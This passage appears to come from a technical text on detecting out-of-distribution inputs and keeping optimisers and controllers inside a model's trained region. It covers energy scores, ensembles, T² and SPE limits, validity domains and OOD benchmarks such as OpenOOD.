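The energy score, which ViM combines with the residual, uses information that softmax discards. It is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, so adding 5 to every score lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), an in-distribution image and a picture of a street number have softmax confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

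Both measures can fail badly far from the data. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The outermost regions extend to infinity, so the class scores there keep changing at a constant rate. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence tends to 100% as an input moves outward in almost any direction, unless two classes have identical weights in the outermost region.

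If the gap between two class scores is 1 at some distance from the origin and grows in proportion to that distance, confidence is 73% there and 99.995% ten times further out. Dividing all scores by a constant only moves this rise further out. If the top class score keeps growing, the energy score also makes the input look increasingly normal. T² on the raw inputs avoids this problem because it grows with the square of the distance.

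The theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have fixed limits. It also doesn't apply to radial basis function networks, whose units respond to closeness to individual training points. Hein and colleagues also prove that these networks give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

### Gaussian processes and networks that keep distances

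A Gaussian process treats the unknown function's values at different inputs as jointly normal, with covariances given by a kernel k. Its variance at an input x is

k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + ςI)⁻¹ kₓ,

where K contains the kernel values between training inputs, kₓ contains those between x and each training input, and ς allows for noise. With a Gaussian kernel, kₓ shrinks to zero far from the data and the variance rises to its maximum, k(x, x). For a single training record without noise, it reaches 39% of the maximum at half a kernel width from the record, 86% at one width and 99.97% at two. Like the SPE of kernel PCA, it therefore levels off far from the data.

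This formula doesn't use the training outputs, so once the kernel is fixed, the variance is another distance statistic. The engineer uses the outputs earlier, to fit a separate kernel width for each input variable. A variable with little effect on the output gets a large width, so an unusual sand colour would hardly raise the variance.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) brings this behaviour to neural networks. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process and limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances between inputs, so that different inputs keep different features. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), SNGP was competitive with an ensemble at detecting OOD images and OOD requests to a virtual assistant, and needed about as much computation to run as a single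 network. Deep deterministic uncertainty constrains the hidden layers in a similar way but fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, so it is closely related to the Mahalanobis detector.

### When an ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different random initialization. The spread of their predictions is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This estimate doesn't compare new inputs with the training data, so it detects extrapolation only if the networks happen to extrapolate differently.

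Suppose the true relation is y = x², and five ReLU networks learn it from noiseless data spread evenly between 0 and 4. Each approximates the curve with straight pieces. Their last bends lie on the curve at x = 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6, after which each network follows a straight line through (4, 16). The slopes of these lines range from 7.2 to 7.6. At x = 10, the networks predict 59.2, 59.8, 60.4, 61.0 and 61.6. Their standard deviation is 0.95, but the correct answer is 100, so the average is wrong by about 42 standard deviations. At x = 20, it is wrong by 105 standard deviations. A distance check would have flagged x = 10, which has a T² of 48, because no training input has a T² above 3.

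Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trace such failures to the straight pieces these networks are built from. On a test function whose waves change frequency with distance from the origin, their ensembles made confident errors far from the data.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions also depends on how its networks were trained. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows this with two extreme cases. In one, the data leave open whether an event has a probability of 1% or 99%. In a faithful ensemble, half the networks would predict each value. But the usual training loss favors a prediction between the two, so every well-trained network predicts 50% and the networks no longer disagree.

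The second case is a linear model with more weights than training records. Gradient descent never changes the weights in directions where the data don't vary, so the weights keep their random starting values in those directions. The variance of the predictions is then the variance of those starting values times the squared length of the part of the input outside the training subspace. That squared length is essentially SPE, and the variance of the starting values is a setting chosen before training.

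Larger networks show the same weakness in practice. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of carbon structures and built 100-member ensembles in four ways, including random starts and resampled training data. They stretched and compressed crystals of graphene, graphite and diamond beyond the range of the training data. The spread of the ensembles' predictions rose a little at first, then levelled off or even fell while the error kept growing. Another kind of network also became overconfident.

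Kurniawan and colleagues checked whether saturating units in the networks were the cause, but these units also saturated on familiar structures. They learned more from a PCA of the atoms' surroundings, in which two components captured 98% of the variance. On a plot of those two components, the compressed graphene and graphite and nearly all the diamond structures lay outside the training data. The plot revealed extrapolation that the size of the spread did not, though they did not turn it into a detector.

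More training data can also weaken the signal. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added more training images of those three classes, the layer's weights became nearly certain, so its epistemic uncertainty shrank and its OOD detection got worse.

### Uncertainty compared with distance

Early studies mostly compared uncertainty methods with one another. In 2019, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, found that every method got worse as images became more corrupted, but ensembles held up best.

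A newer engineering comparison, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), uses networks trained to replace slow simulations of airflow. One set of networks was trained on fastback cars and tested on notchbacks and estate cars. Another was trained on airfoils and tested on airfoils at steeper angles, both upwards and downwards. The table gives the AUROC for telling new cases from familiar ones. The dropout method switches off random units and measures how much the prediction varies.

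| Uncertainty signal | Notchbacks | Estate cars | Airfoils at new angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, epistemic | 45% | 68% | 91% |
| Gaussian process, total | 51% | 72% | 85% |
| Dropout | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Five-member ensemble | 56% | 88% | Not tested |

None of the signals flagged the notchbacks, but errors in predicted pressure were only 4–5% higher on them than on fastbacks, so missing them did little harm. The ensemble was clearly best on estate cars. The Gaussian process, which measures distance among learned features, was best on the airfoils, but a range check on the angle, which is one of the model's inputs, would have flagged every new airfoil case.

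For classifiers, a simple distance often detects OOD inputs at least as well as an ensemble. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 89% on OOD inputs close to the normal data and 93% on more distant ones. Softmax confidence reached 86% and 91%, and the better of two basic ensembles of output layers reached 84% and 89%. Mahalanobis distance reached 82% and 92%, so the choice of distance mattered as much as the choice between distance and uncertainty.

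The ranking of scores can reverse when the aim is to find wrong predictions rather than OOD inputs. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based scores were better at detecting OOD images, while confidence-based scores were better at detecting errors.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a network that predicts the energy of materials. On familiar kinds of structure, the rank correlation with the error was 0.26 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.64 for an ensemble of output layers. The study was not designed to rank the methods, and the ensemble had the advantage of being trained on the true energies. On seven datasets of molecules attached to surfaces, the correlations ranged from negative to 0.76, depending on the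 dataset, method and training data.

Their study also shows a kind of error that distance in latent space barely detects. When the network wrongly let a molecule slide along the surface, the result still had much the same neighbours in latent space as a correct one. The ensemble did better than chance on almost all the datasets.

### Why conformal intervals fail under shift

A conformal prediction interval puts a margin around each prediction. For 90% coverage, the engineer sets the margin from the ranked absolute errors on the calibration records, the same way as a conformal limit with a 10% false alarm rate. The guarantee again holds only if a new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Shift may make errors larger, which breaks this condition.

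Suppose calibration errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the 90% margin is about 1.64. If the standard deviation triples on OOD inputs, the same margin covers only 42% of the errors there. Making the margin proportional to the model's uncertainty helps to the extent that the uncertainty grows with the error. If the uncertainty grows by a factor of 2.1 while the error triples, coverage is 75%.

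That shortfall is realistic, since uncertainty on the airfoils grew only about 70–77% as much as the error. After Tangsali and colleagues scaled the uncertainties to match the errors at familiar angles, typical errors at new angles were 4.7 times the scaled uncertainty for the Gaussian process and twice the scaled uncertainty for dropout.

A sample from the new region can help correct the intervals. In Schmid and colleagues' tests without one, the gap between stated and actual coverage averaged more than 35 percentage points for some methods, out of a possible 50. When they refitted the uncertainty models and recalibrated them on data from the new task, the gap fell below 10 points in almost every case. Another remedy is to give more weight to calibration records that resemble the new inputs, but an extrapolated input has few or no such records.

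Conformal limits on T² or SPE keep their guarantee when OOD inputs arrive, because the guarantee covers only the false alarm rate on normal inputs.

### Uncertainty as a third statistic

An engineer can monitor uncertainty alongside T² and SPE by the following rule:

1. Use the epistemic part where the method separates it, such as the spread of an ensemble or the variance of a Gaussian process without the noise term.
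2. Compute it for the calibration inputs and set an upper limit from their ranking. Only the order matters, so the values don't have to be accurate error bars.
3. Flag an input if any of the three statistics exceeds its limit. For an overall false alarm rate of 1%, each can have a third of a percent, which takes at least 299 calibration inputs.
4. Never let low uncertainty cancel a distance alarm. In the example of the five networks, it would have cancelled a correct one.

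Adding uncertainty to distance would break the last rule, because a low value of one could offset a high value of the other. Li and colleagues found that adding softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis distance improved OOD detection only for some networks and datasets.

Adding the model's uncertainty to a score for closeness to the training data is more useful for deciding which predictions to check first. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studied networks that predict how an environment responds to actions. The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.68 for actions typical of the task but only 0.03 for random ones. Averaging disagreement with a closeness score ranked the errors better overall than disagreement alone.

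## Keeping an optimiser or controller inside the trained region

Engineers also use models to choose inputs. An optimiser searches for the concrete recipe with the highest predicted strength, and a controller searches for the fuel flow that should bring a boiler to the right pressure. Both make extrapolation more likely, because a search for the best prediction tends to end at an input where the model's error makes the input look better than it is.

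A model can be accurate for most recipes and still be badly wrong about the one that an optimiser picks. Suppose 1,000 candidate recipes all have the same true strength, but only 900 resemble the training data. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 megapascal (MPa) for those 900 and 4 MPa for the other 100, and they average zero in both groups. The optimiser picks the recipe with the highest prediction, which will almost always come from the smaller group, and its predicted strength will be about 10 MPa too high on average.

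Correlated variables add to the problem. If the model is linear and the only limits are the range of each variable, the optimum lies at a corner of the box formed by those ranges, and most corners contain no training data. Optimising a nonlinear model can also lead to a region without data. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, trained a neural network to predict critics' scores for wine and searched for the best chemical composition. The result combined high acidity with high pH, although acidic wines have a low pH. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, call this exploitation of a model's errors "objective hacking".

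### T² and SPE as constraints

The usual remedy is to let the optimiser consider only inputs that would pass the monitor:

maximise f(x), subject to T²(x) ≤ L_T and SPE(x) ≤ L_S.

Here f(x) is the prediction, and L_T and L_S are the control limits. The inputs that satisfy both constraints form a validity domain, the region where the user trusts the model.

This example uses the earlier pair of standardised variables, a and b, which have a correlation of 0.9. PCA keeps one component, and the limits are 7.88 for T² and 0.79 for SPE, each with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Both variables range from −3.5 to 3.5 in the training data, and a linear model predicts an output of 2a − b. The table shows the best input under different constraints, with the range limits applied in every case.

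| Added constraint | a | b | Prediction | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | −3.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| T² only | 3.5 | −3.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| SPE only | 3.5 | 2.24 | 4.76 | 8.7 | 0.79 |
| T² and SPE | 3.36 | 2.11 | 4.62 | 7.88 | 0.79 |
| Full distance | 2.82 | 2.05 | 3.59 | 6.2 | 0.30 |

The T² limit alone has no effect, because the deviations in a and b cancel in the retained score. The SPE limit alone rules out the impossible combination of high a and low b, but the search then moves along the retained component to the edge of the range. With both limits, b ends up well above average even though raising b lowers the prediction, because high values of a occur with high values of b in the reference data.

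The optimum under both limits lies exactly on each. Normal inputs rarely fall near this corner of the accepted region, but an optimiser can move there directly. A limit on the full distance, which is a weighted sum of T² and SPE, excludes the corner. That makes it a better choice for optimisation here, at the same overall false alarm rate of 1%.

The false alarm rate is less informative in this setting because it describes normal inputs that arrive at random, whereas the optimum of a linear model always lies on the boundary. Choosing the limit then mainly means deciding how far from the data to trust the model.

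### Hard limits and penalties

Instead of forbidding inputs beyond a limit, an engineer can subtract a penalty from the prediction. In the example, this means maximising

2a − b − γ × (T² + 10 × SPE),

where the expression in brackets is the full distance and γ is a weight. A weight of 0.195 gives the same solution as the last row of the table.

However, the right penalty weight depends on the model. If the output became twice as sensitive to both variables, the same weight would allow a full distance of 37 instead of 9.2, unless the search reached the range limits first. A hard limit would still stop the search at 9.2. A penalty also pulls the solution towards the centre of the data even when a hard limit would not have affected it. But the problem is often much easier to solve with a penalty.

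### The prediction profiler

JMP's prediction profiler uses hard limits. It draws a curve for each input variable, showing how the prediction changes with that variable while the others stay fixed, and users move sliders to explore the model. Ash and colleagues added one setting that warns users when they move beyond the extrapolation limit and another that removes the parts of the curves beyond it. The same limit applies to the optimiser, a genetic algorithm that improves a population of candidate inputs over many rounds.

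For linear regression, the limit is usually the highest leverage in the training data. This defines an ellipsoid that contains the convex hull of the training records, so an input can be outside the hull but still within the limit. This is useful with many variables, because almost every normal input then lies outside the hull. But a single unusual record can enlarge the ellipsoid considerably. The alternative is a limit of two or three times the average leverage, which for the diabetes data would be about 0.1 instead of 0.18.

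In that model, the unconstrained optimum was the impossible patient with a leverage of 8.62, whose predicted disease progression was also far outside the observed range. With the constraint, the optimiser found a patient whose cholesterol values were consistent with one another.

In the second case, a company makes steel drive shafts by pressing and heating metal powder. If any part has a pitted surface, the company must scrap the entire production run. Ash and colleagues fitted a series of small neural networks to records of 6,253 runs, 4.5% of which had failed. They then searched for settings that minimised both the risk of failure and the shrinkage of the parts, first without a constraint and then with a three-sigma limit on Regularized T². The unconstrained optimum broke the correlations among many process variables, while the constrained optimum preserved them and had practically the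 same predicted desirability.

Nobody made parts at either setting, so the comparison uses only predicted desirability. The engineers chose the optimum closer to the data, where predicted desirability was almost as high. The model predicted shrinkage much better than failure. It explained 83% of the variance in shrinkage in held-out runs. At the chosen threshold, only 13% of the held-out runs it flagged as failures had failed.

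### Working backwards from a desired product

Manufacturers often know what quality they want and need the process conditions that will produce it. PLS model inversion finds them in two steps:

1. Find scores t for which the model predicts the desired quality.
2. Convert the scores into process conditions, x = Pt, where the columns of P describe how each component combines the variables.

A solution built this way always has an SPE of zero, because multiplying P by any set of scores gives a point in the model's plane. In the cholesterol example, every patient built from scores would have consistent HDL, LDL and total cholesterol. Because the method guarantees an SPE of zero, that value gives no independent evidence that a plant can run under the proposed conditions. Only T² can still show that a solution is extreme.

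If there are more components than quality measurements, many combinations of scores give the same prediction. Arnese-Feffin and colleagues choose among them with a penalty on T², which favours conditions near the centre of past production. They prefer penalties to hard limits because a single matrix formula then gives the solution, whereas a hard limit on T² requires an iterative search. However, the penalty also pulls the predicted quality away from the target and towards the average past product. Requiring the prediction to equal the target prevents this, provided the other constraints still allow a solution.

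Their example has six past products, five process variables and one quality measurement, which ranged from 62 to 436. When they set a target quality of −20, the conditions that would actually produce it lay beyond the limits for both T² and SPE. With a small penalty on T², the solution left the trusted region. A hard limit kept it at the boundary, and a penalty 30 times larger brought it inside. They write that the target itself is questionable in such a case.

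An optimiser that searches over the process variables rather than the scores can enforce hard limits on individual variables, but SPE can then grow. In one test, Arnese-Feffin and colleagues required one variable to stay below 7, although its lowest past value was 7.5, and another to stay above 20. SPE rose well beyond its limit. Adding a small penalty on SPE brought it back within the limit. A hard limit on SPE gave almost the same conditions but took more computation.

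### Predictive control

A model predictive controller plans a series of future moves, carries out the first, then takes new measurements and plans again. Its model receives past measurements and planned moves together, so both affect T² and SPE. Laurí, Sanchis and colleagues developed a version that plans in the score space of a PLS model and limits T² and SPE (*Latent Variable based Model Predictive Control*, 2013).

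One method divides T² and SPE by the limits that contain 95% of the data used to fit the model. Each index must then stay at or below 1, or somewhat higher if the engineer wants to permit a little extrapolation. Its developers reject penalties because they know of no way to choose weights that keep predictions valid in every situation.

Past measurements are harder to handle. If recent measurements alone make an index 1.2, the controller may have no future moves that bring it below 1. Laurí and colleagues therefore set the past measurements to zero, their average value, when computing the indices. The constraint then applies only to the moves the controller can still change.

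The limits are curved, which makes planning slower, so the controller first solves the problem without them. If the plan breaks a limit, the controller adds a flat boundary that touches the curved one and solves the problem again. If time runs out, it can stop after any round and use the latest plan, although that plan may still exceed a limit.

They tested this on a simulated boiler, in which the controller adjusts the flow of fuel and water to regulate steam pressure and water level. Under ordinary conditions, controllers with and without limits performed similarly. They then made large changes to the target pressure, the load on the boiler and the target water level:

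- **No limits.** The controller could reach any target, but changing the pressure disturbed the water level the most.
- **Limits that counted past data.** This disturbance was smallest, but control became biased after the water-level target changed. The boiler was then operating far outside the fitted region, and its history kept the indices at or near their limits.
- **Limits that ignored past data.** The disturbance was slightly larger than with past data counted, but still much smaller than without limits, and the bias disappeared.

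These indices ignore past measurements, but the prediction depends on them, so the model may be extrapolating even when both indices are below 1. A separate monitor that includes past measurements can warn operators of this without restricting the controller. The evidence for the method is limited to one simulated boiler.

### Domains with bends, holes and clusters

T² and SPE define a single convex region, as does the convex hull. Either region can include areas without data, and an optimiser may choose a point there. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis*, propose checking the shape of the data before choosing between the hull and a more flexible boundary.

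Their check uses persistent homology, which places a small ball around every data point and grows all the balls together. Separate clusters remain apart until the balls are large enough to bridge the gap, and a hole remains until the balls fill it. Clusters and holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes are probably real features of the data.

If the check finds either, the method fits a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary from normal data alone. It accepts an input x if

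α₁ exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + α₂ exp(−γ‖x − x₂‖²) + … ≥ ρ.

Each term is a bump centred on a training point, and training sets the weights α and the threshold ρ. The region can bend, contain holes or consist of several pieces. It can also leave out a few stray training points, which a hull must include.

Schweidtmann and colleagues created eight two-dimensional datasets from a known function, trained a network on each and minimised the network's prediction. The table gives the prediction error at the optimum for five of the datasets.

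| Shape of the data | Error with convex hull | Error with one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On the banana-shaped data, the hull allowed a point in the empty bend, where the network predicted −5.2 but the true value was about +3.3. The plain box has no bend or hole, but a few noisy points stretched its hull into an area with hardly any data.

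The topological check would not have prevented either error. A banana-shaped region is one connected piece without a hole, so the procedure would choose the hull, which did worst on this shape. The check can rule out a hull, but a hull that passes may still be unsafe.

Schweidtmann and colleagues also applied the method to about 10,000 records, with 20 inputs, from an Italian sulphur recovery plant. The check found holes and a separate cluster in the data, and the optimiser took a third of a second to find a setting for one air flow. They could not test whether the setting would work because they had no physical model of the plant.

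### Comparing six kinds of constraint

Shi and colleagues compared six validity domains on seven mathematical functions with known minima. The domains were the hull, the one-class SVM, T², SPE, a limit on the distance to the nearest training record, and an isolation forest. For each function they drew ten datasets of 1,000 points and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network to each dataset, giving 210 optimisation problems.

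The trees in an isolation forest split the data on randomly chosen variables at randomly chosen values. A few splits are usually enough to separate an outlier from the other points, while a point in a dense area takes many. The constraint requires the solution to lie deep in every tree.

The table shows how much of the gap between the unconstrained result and the true minimum each constraint closed, and how much it reduced the prediction error at the optimum.

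| Constraint | Gap closed | Error reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73% | 82% |
| One-class SVM | 62% | 75% |
| Nearest record | 58% | 63% |
| T² | 46% | 52% |
| Convex hull | 44% | 50% |
| SPE | 21% | 23% |

Every constraint improved the average result, but the ranking is weak evidence about T² and SPE as a pair because the study never used them together. SPE also had almost nothing to measure, because the model kept all but one of the components and the data came from normal distributions that did not lie near a flat subspace.

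The design also favoured constraints that keep solutions near the centre of the data, because the training points were centred on the true minimum. On one function, the linear regression explained only 5% of the variation. With the isolation forest as a constraint, it still produced solutions with an average value of 47, compared with 3,941 without constraints and 236 for the best training points (lower is better). A model that poor can't have located the minimum, so the low values must be due mostly to the constraint.

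In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues removed the points closest to the minimum. The isolation forest still gave the best result in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model, but the remaining data surrounded the minimum. The six constraints also differed in tightness. For example, the hull accepted all the training points, while the T² limit was set to accept 95% of normal inputs. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of a region's shape and size.

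### Enlarging the hull or adding the output

Zhu and Burer (2024) report in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* that Maragno and colleagues enlarge the hull so that the optimum can lie slightly outside the data.

Zhu and Burer's own method makes the hull constraint stricter by adding the output as another dimension. An input and its predicted output must together lie within the hull of the measured input-output pairs. This rules out predictions better than any weighted average of measured results could justify.

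They illustrate it with the function (x − 1.75)², measured at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. A straight line fitted to these points slopes upwards, so minimising it within the ordinary hull gives x = 1. The line predicts 0.09 there, but the measured value is 0.56. The extended hull excludes the point (1, 0.09) and moves the solution to about 1.37, closer to the true minimum at 1.75. The prediction error falls from 0.47 to 0.14.

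In 37,800 experiments on the same seven functions, the extended hull had a smaller prediction error than the ordinary hull in more than 55% of cases, and a tie was the most common single result. The isolation forest did less well than in the earlier comparison. When the training points were spread evenly, its median error was higher than a simple range check's on two of the seven functions.

A more accurate prediction does not guarantee a better decision. In a test that set the prices of two competing products, the extended hull reduced the median prediction error to 16% of the error with a range check, and violations of the limit on demand to 11%. But the median error in the optimal revenue was almost 11 times as large, and the chosen prices were 17 times as far from the best ones. Zhu and Burer still see an advantage in the extended hull because a plan that breaks its constraints can't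 be truly optimal, though a company that can tolerate small violations might disagree.

### Training the model to be pessimistic

All these methods leave the model unchanged and restrict the search. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, instead train the model to give low predictions where an optimiser would otherwise find falsely high ones. During training, they repeat three steps:

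1. Start from a training input and change it in 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises the current prediction fastest.
2. Adjust the model to lower its prediction for the resulting input and raise its predictions for the training data.
3. At the same time, keep fitting the measured outputs.

The quantity that training minimises is

½ × (mean squared error) + α × (mean prediction at inputs found by the search − mean prediction at training inputs).

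If the weight α is too small, the falsely high predictions remain. If it is too large, the model scores every design outside the data poorly, and the optimiser can't improve on existing ones. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically to limit the difference in the second bracket. The final search also takes 50 steps and starts from the best known design, so it stays in the region where the model was trained to make cautious predictions.

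They prove that, under several assumptions and with a large enough α, the average prediction for the inputs found by the search is no higher than their average true value. The guarantee covers only the average, so the model's prediction for a particular design can still be too high.

A test of conservative models covered seven design problems, including superconductors, proteins, robot bodies and a robot controller with 5,126 parameters. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best one. Normalised scores averaged 0.985 for conservative models, 0.852 for an ensemble of ordinary models and 0.750 for a single ordinary model. On one robot-body task, the single model's best proposal scored 0.293, although the training data already contained a design scoring 0.565. Only the conservative model improved on the best training design in every task.

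The conservative model did not do better on every task. On short DNA sequences, it scored 0.945 and the single ordinary model scored 0.977. Scoring the best of 128 proposals also suits a laboratory that can test them all, but is less informative for a user who can try only one. In three of the tasks, another learned model replaced the real measurement, and that model may be wrong about unusual designs.

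Unlike limits on T² and SPE, conservative training can't be applied to a finished model without retraining it. It also provides no alarm, and a different or longer search may reach inputs where training didn't make the model's predictions conservative.

### Later methods for optimising from fixed data

Later work changes the model's training objective in other ways. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao and Nguyen, 2025) adds a penalty on sharpness, which is roughly how abruptly a model responds to small changes. The penalty can be combined with many existing methods and improved performance by up to 9.6%. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that when the user only needs to find the best designs, the model should be trained to rank designs rather than predict their exact values.

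Other methods add a model of the designs themselves. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes one, DEMO, that finds promising designs with an ordinary model and then pulls them back towards known designs with a diffusion model, a network that generates new examples resembling its training data. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses a diffusion model to predict a design's outcome and the uncertainty of that prediction. According to the paper, ordinary diffusion training does not ensure that the predictions rank designs correctly.

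Inverse models map a desired outcome directly to a design, much like PLS inversion, but they aren't limited to linear relations. As with the request for a quality of −20, asking for a better outcome than any in the data requires the model to extrapolate, even if the designs it returns look familiar.

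## Testing a detector before relying on it

A control limit fixes how often a detector flags normal inputs. It doesn't determine how many OOD inputs the detector will catch, because that depends on which ones arrive. Nobody can collect a sample of everything that might, but an engineer can test the detector on shifts similar to those expected:

1. Check the false alarm rate on fresh normal data.
2. Build shifts that resemble the expected ones.
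3. Measure the detection rate separately for each kind and size of shift.
4. Measure whether rejecting the flagged inputs lowers the prediction error.

Fresh normal data means records that were not used to fit the model or set the limit. They should come from a later period or from other batches, as future inputs will. If the true false alarm rate is 1%, 1,000 independent records will usually produce between 4 and 17 alarms. A hundred records are too few, because even a detector with a true rate of 3% has a 5% chance of raising no alarms on them.

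An engineer can create a realistic shift by leaving a natural group out of the training data, such as one hospital, one month, one class or one cluster of concrete recipes. They refit the model and the detector, then test both on the omitted group as if it were new data. This tests only differences found in past records, so simulated faults are a useful addition. Adding a constant to one sensor's readings imitates drift. Shuffling one variable among the records keeps its range but breaks its correlations with the other variables.

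The size of a fault matters as much as its kind. Suppose two variables each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the T² limit has a 1% false alarm rate. If one sensor reads half a standard deviation too high, T² flags about 5% of inputs. The rate rises to 29% for an offset of one standard deviation and 95% for an offset of two. An average detection rate over these sizes would depend mostly on which sizes the engineer chose to include.

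Suppose a model of concrete strength has an average error of 2.0 MPa on 1,000 test recipes, and the detector flags 100 of them. If the average error is 5.6 MPa on the flagged recipes and 1.6 MPa on the rest, rejecting the flagged ones lowers the error by a fifth. Rejecting 100 recipes at random would leave it at about 2.0 MPa. If the detector does no better than that, it is detecting differences that don't affect the model's error. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) presents FD-Shifts, a framework for comparing OOD detectors with other ways of predicting a classifier's mistakes.

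### Equal AUROC, different detection

The AUROC is the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, but they may be the only ones an operator would tolerate.

Suppose detector A scores half of the OOD inputs higher than any normal input, but scores the other half just like normal inputs. Detector B scores every OOD input higher than 75% of the normal inputs and lower than the rest. With either detector, a random OOD input outscores a random normal one 75% of the time, so both have an AUROC of 75%.

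| False alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 0% |
| 30% | 65% | 100% |

Detector B is better for a user who can inspect a third of all inputs but useless for one who can inspect only 1%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the usual measures for giving too little weight to the choice of threshold. They propose the area under the threshold curve, which penalises poor separation between normal and OOD scores. An engineer who already knows the acceptable false alarm rate can report the detection rate at that rate.

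### OpenOOD

For a long time, researchers tested their detectors on different images, which made the results hard to compare. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on 40 methods, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet or a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the normal images. They also kept separate OOD images for tuning, because some earlier studies had tuned their detectors on the test images.

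The benchmark divides OOD images into near and far. In its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near images differ from normal ones only in their classes, while far images also come from a clearly different domain. For CIFAR-10, the near images are small photographs of other objects, and the far ones include digits and textures. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide OOD images this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD collections by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore score lower on ImageNet's near group partly because of how the researchers defined it.

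The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods. ASH prunes the network's features before computing a confidence score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88% | 91% | 76% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84% | 90% | 55% | 74% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 90% | 92% | 77% | 86% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91% | 93% | 71% | 90% |
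| ViM | 89% | 93% | 72% | 93% |
| ASH | 75% | 78% | 78% | 96% |

None of these methods is the best on every benchmark. ASH is the best on ImageNet but by far the worst on CIFAR-10, while nearest neighbours do well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on ImageNet's near-OOD group.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the normal images. On ImageNet's near group, the AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points because the detectors flagged many of the added pictures. These pictures also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 76% to 54%, so many of the flags may be useful to someone who wants warnings of unreliable predictions.

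### Scores in 2026

Papers from 2026 report better averages on far OOD images, but the results still depend on the network and the test collection. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) rescales an existing score using statistics that networks normally average away. With ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the best version had an AUROC of 96% over four far collections and missed 17% of OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate. Catalyst barely improved on SCALE, an established method related to ASH, at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, a near shift.

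SCALE had an AUROC of 95% in those ResNet-50 tests. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two newer networks, using five collections of far-OOD images from OpenOOD and earlier work. SCALE averaged 88% with ConvNeXt-B but 29% with Swin-B, where it usually ranked OOD images as more normal than normal ones. The paper's own method raised the best average for Swin-B to 92%, but still missed 37% of OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate.

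The test collection matters just as much. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that, with the same ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 90% on textures but 64% on iNaturalist's plants. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares images with class names and with unrelated words. On NINCO, one of the near collections, it had an AUROC of 84% and missed 61% of the images at a 5% false alarm rate. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports good averages for its method but not the best score on every collection.

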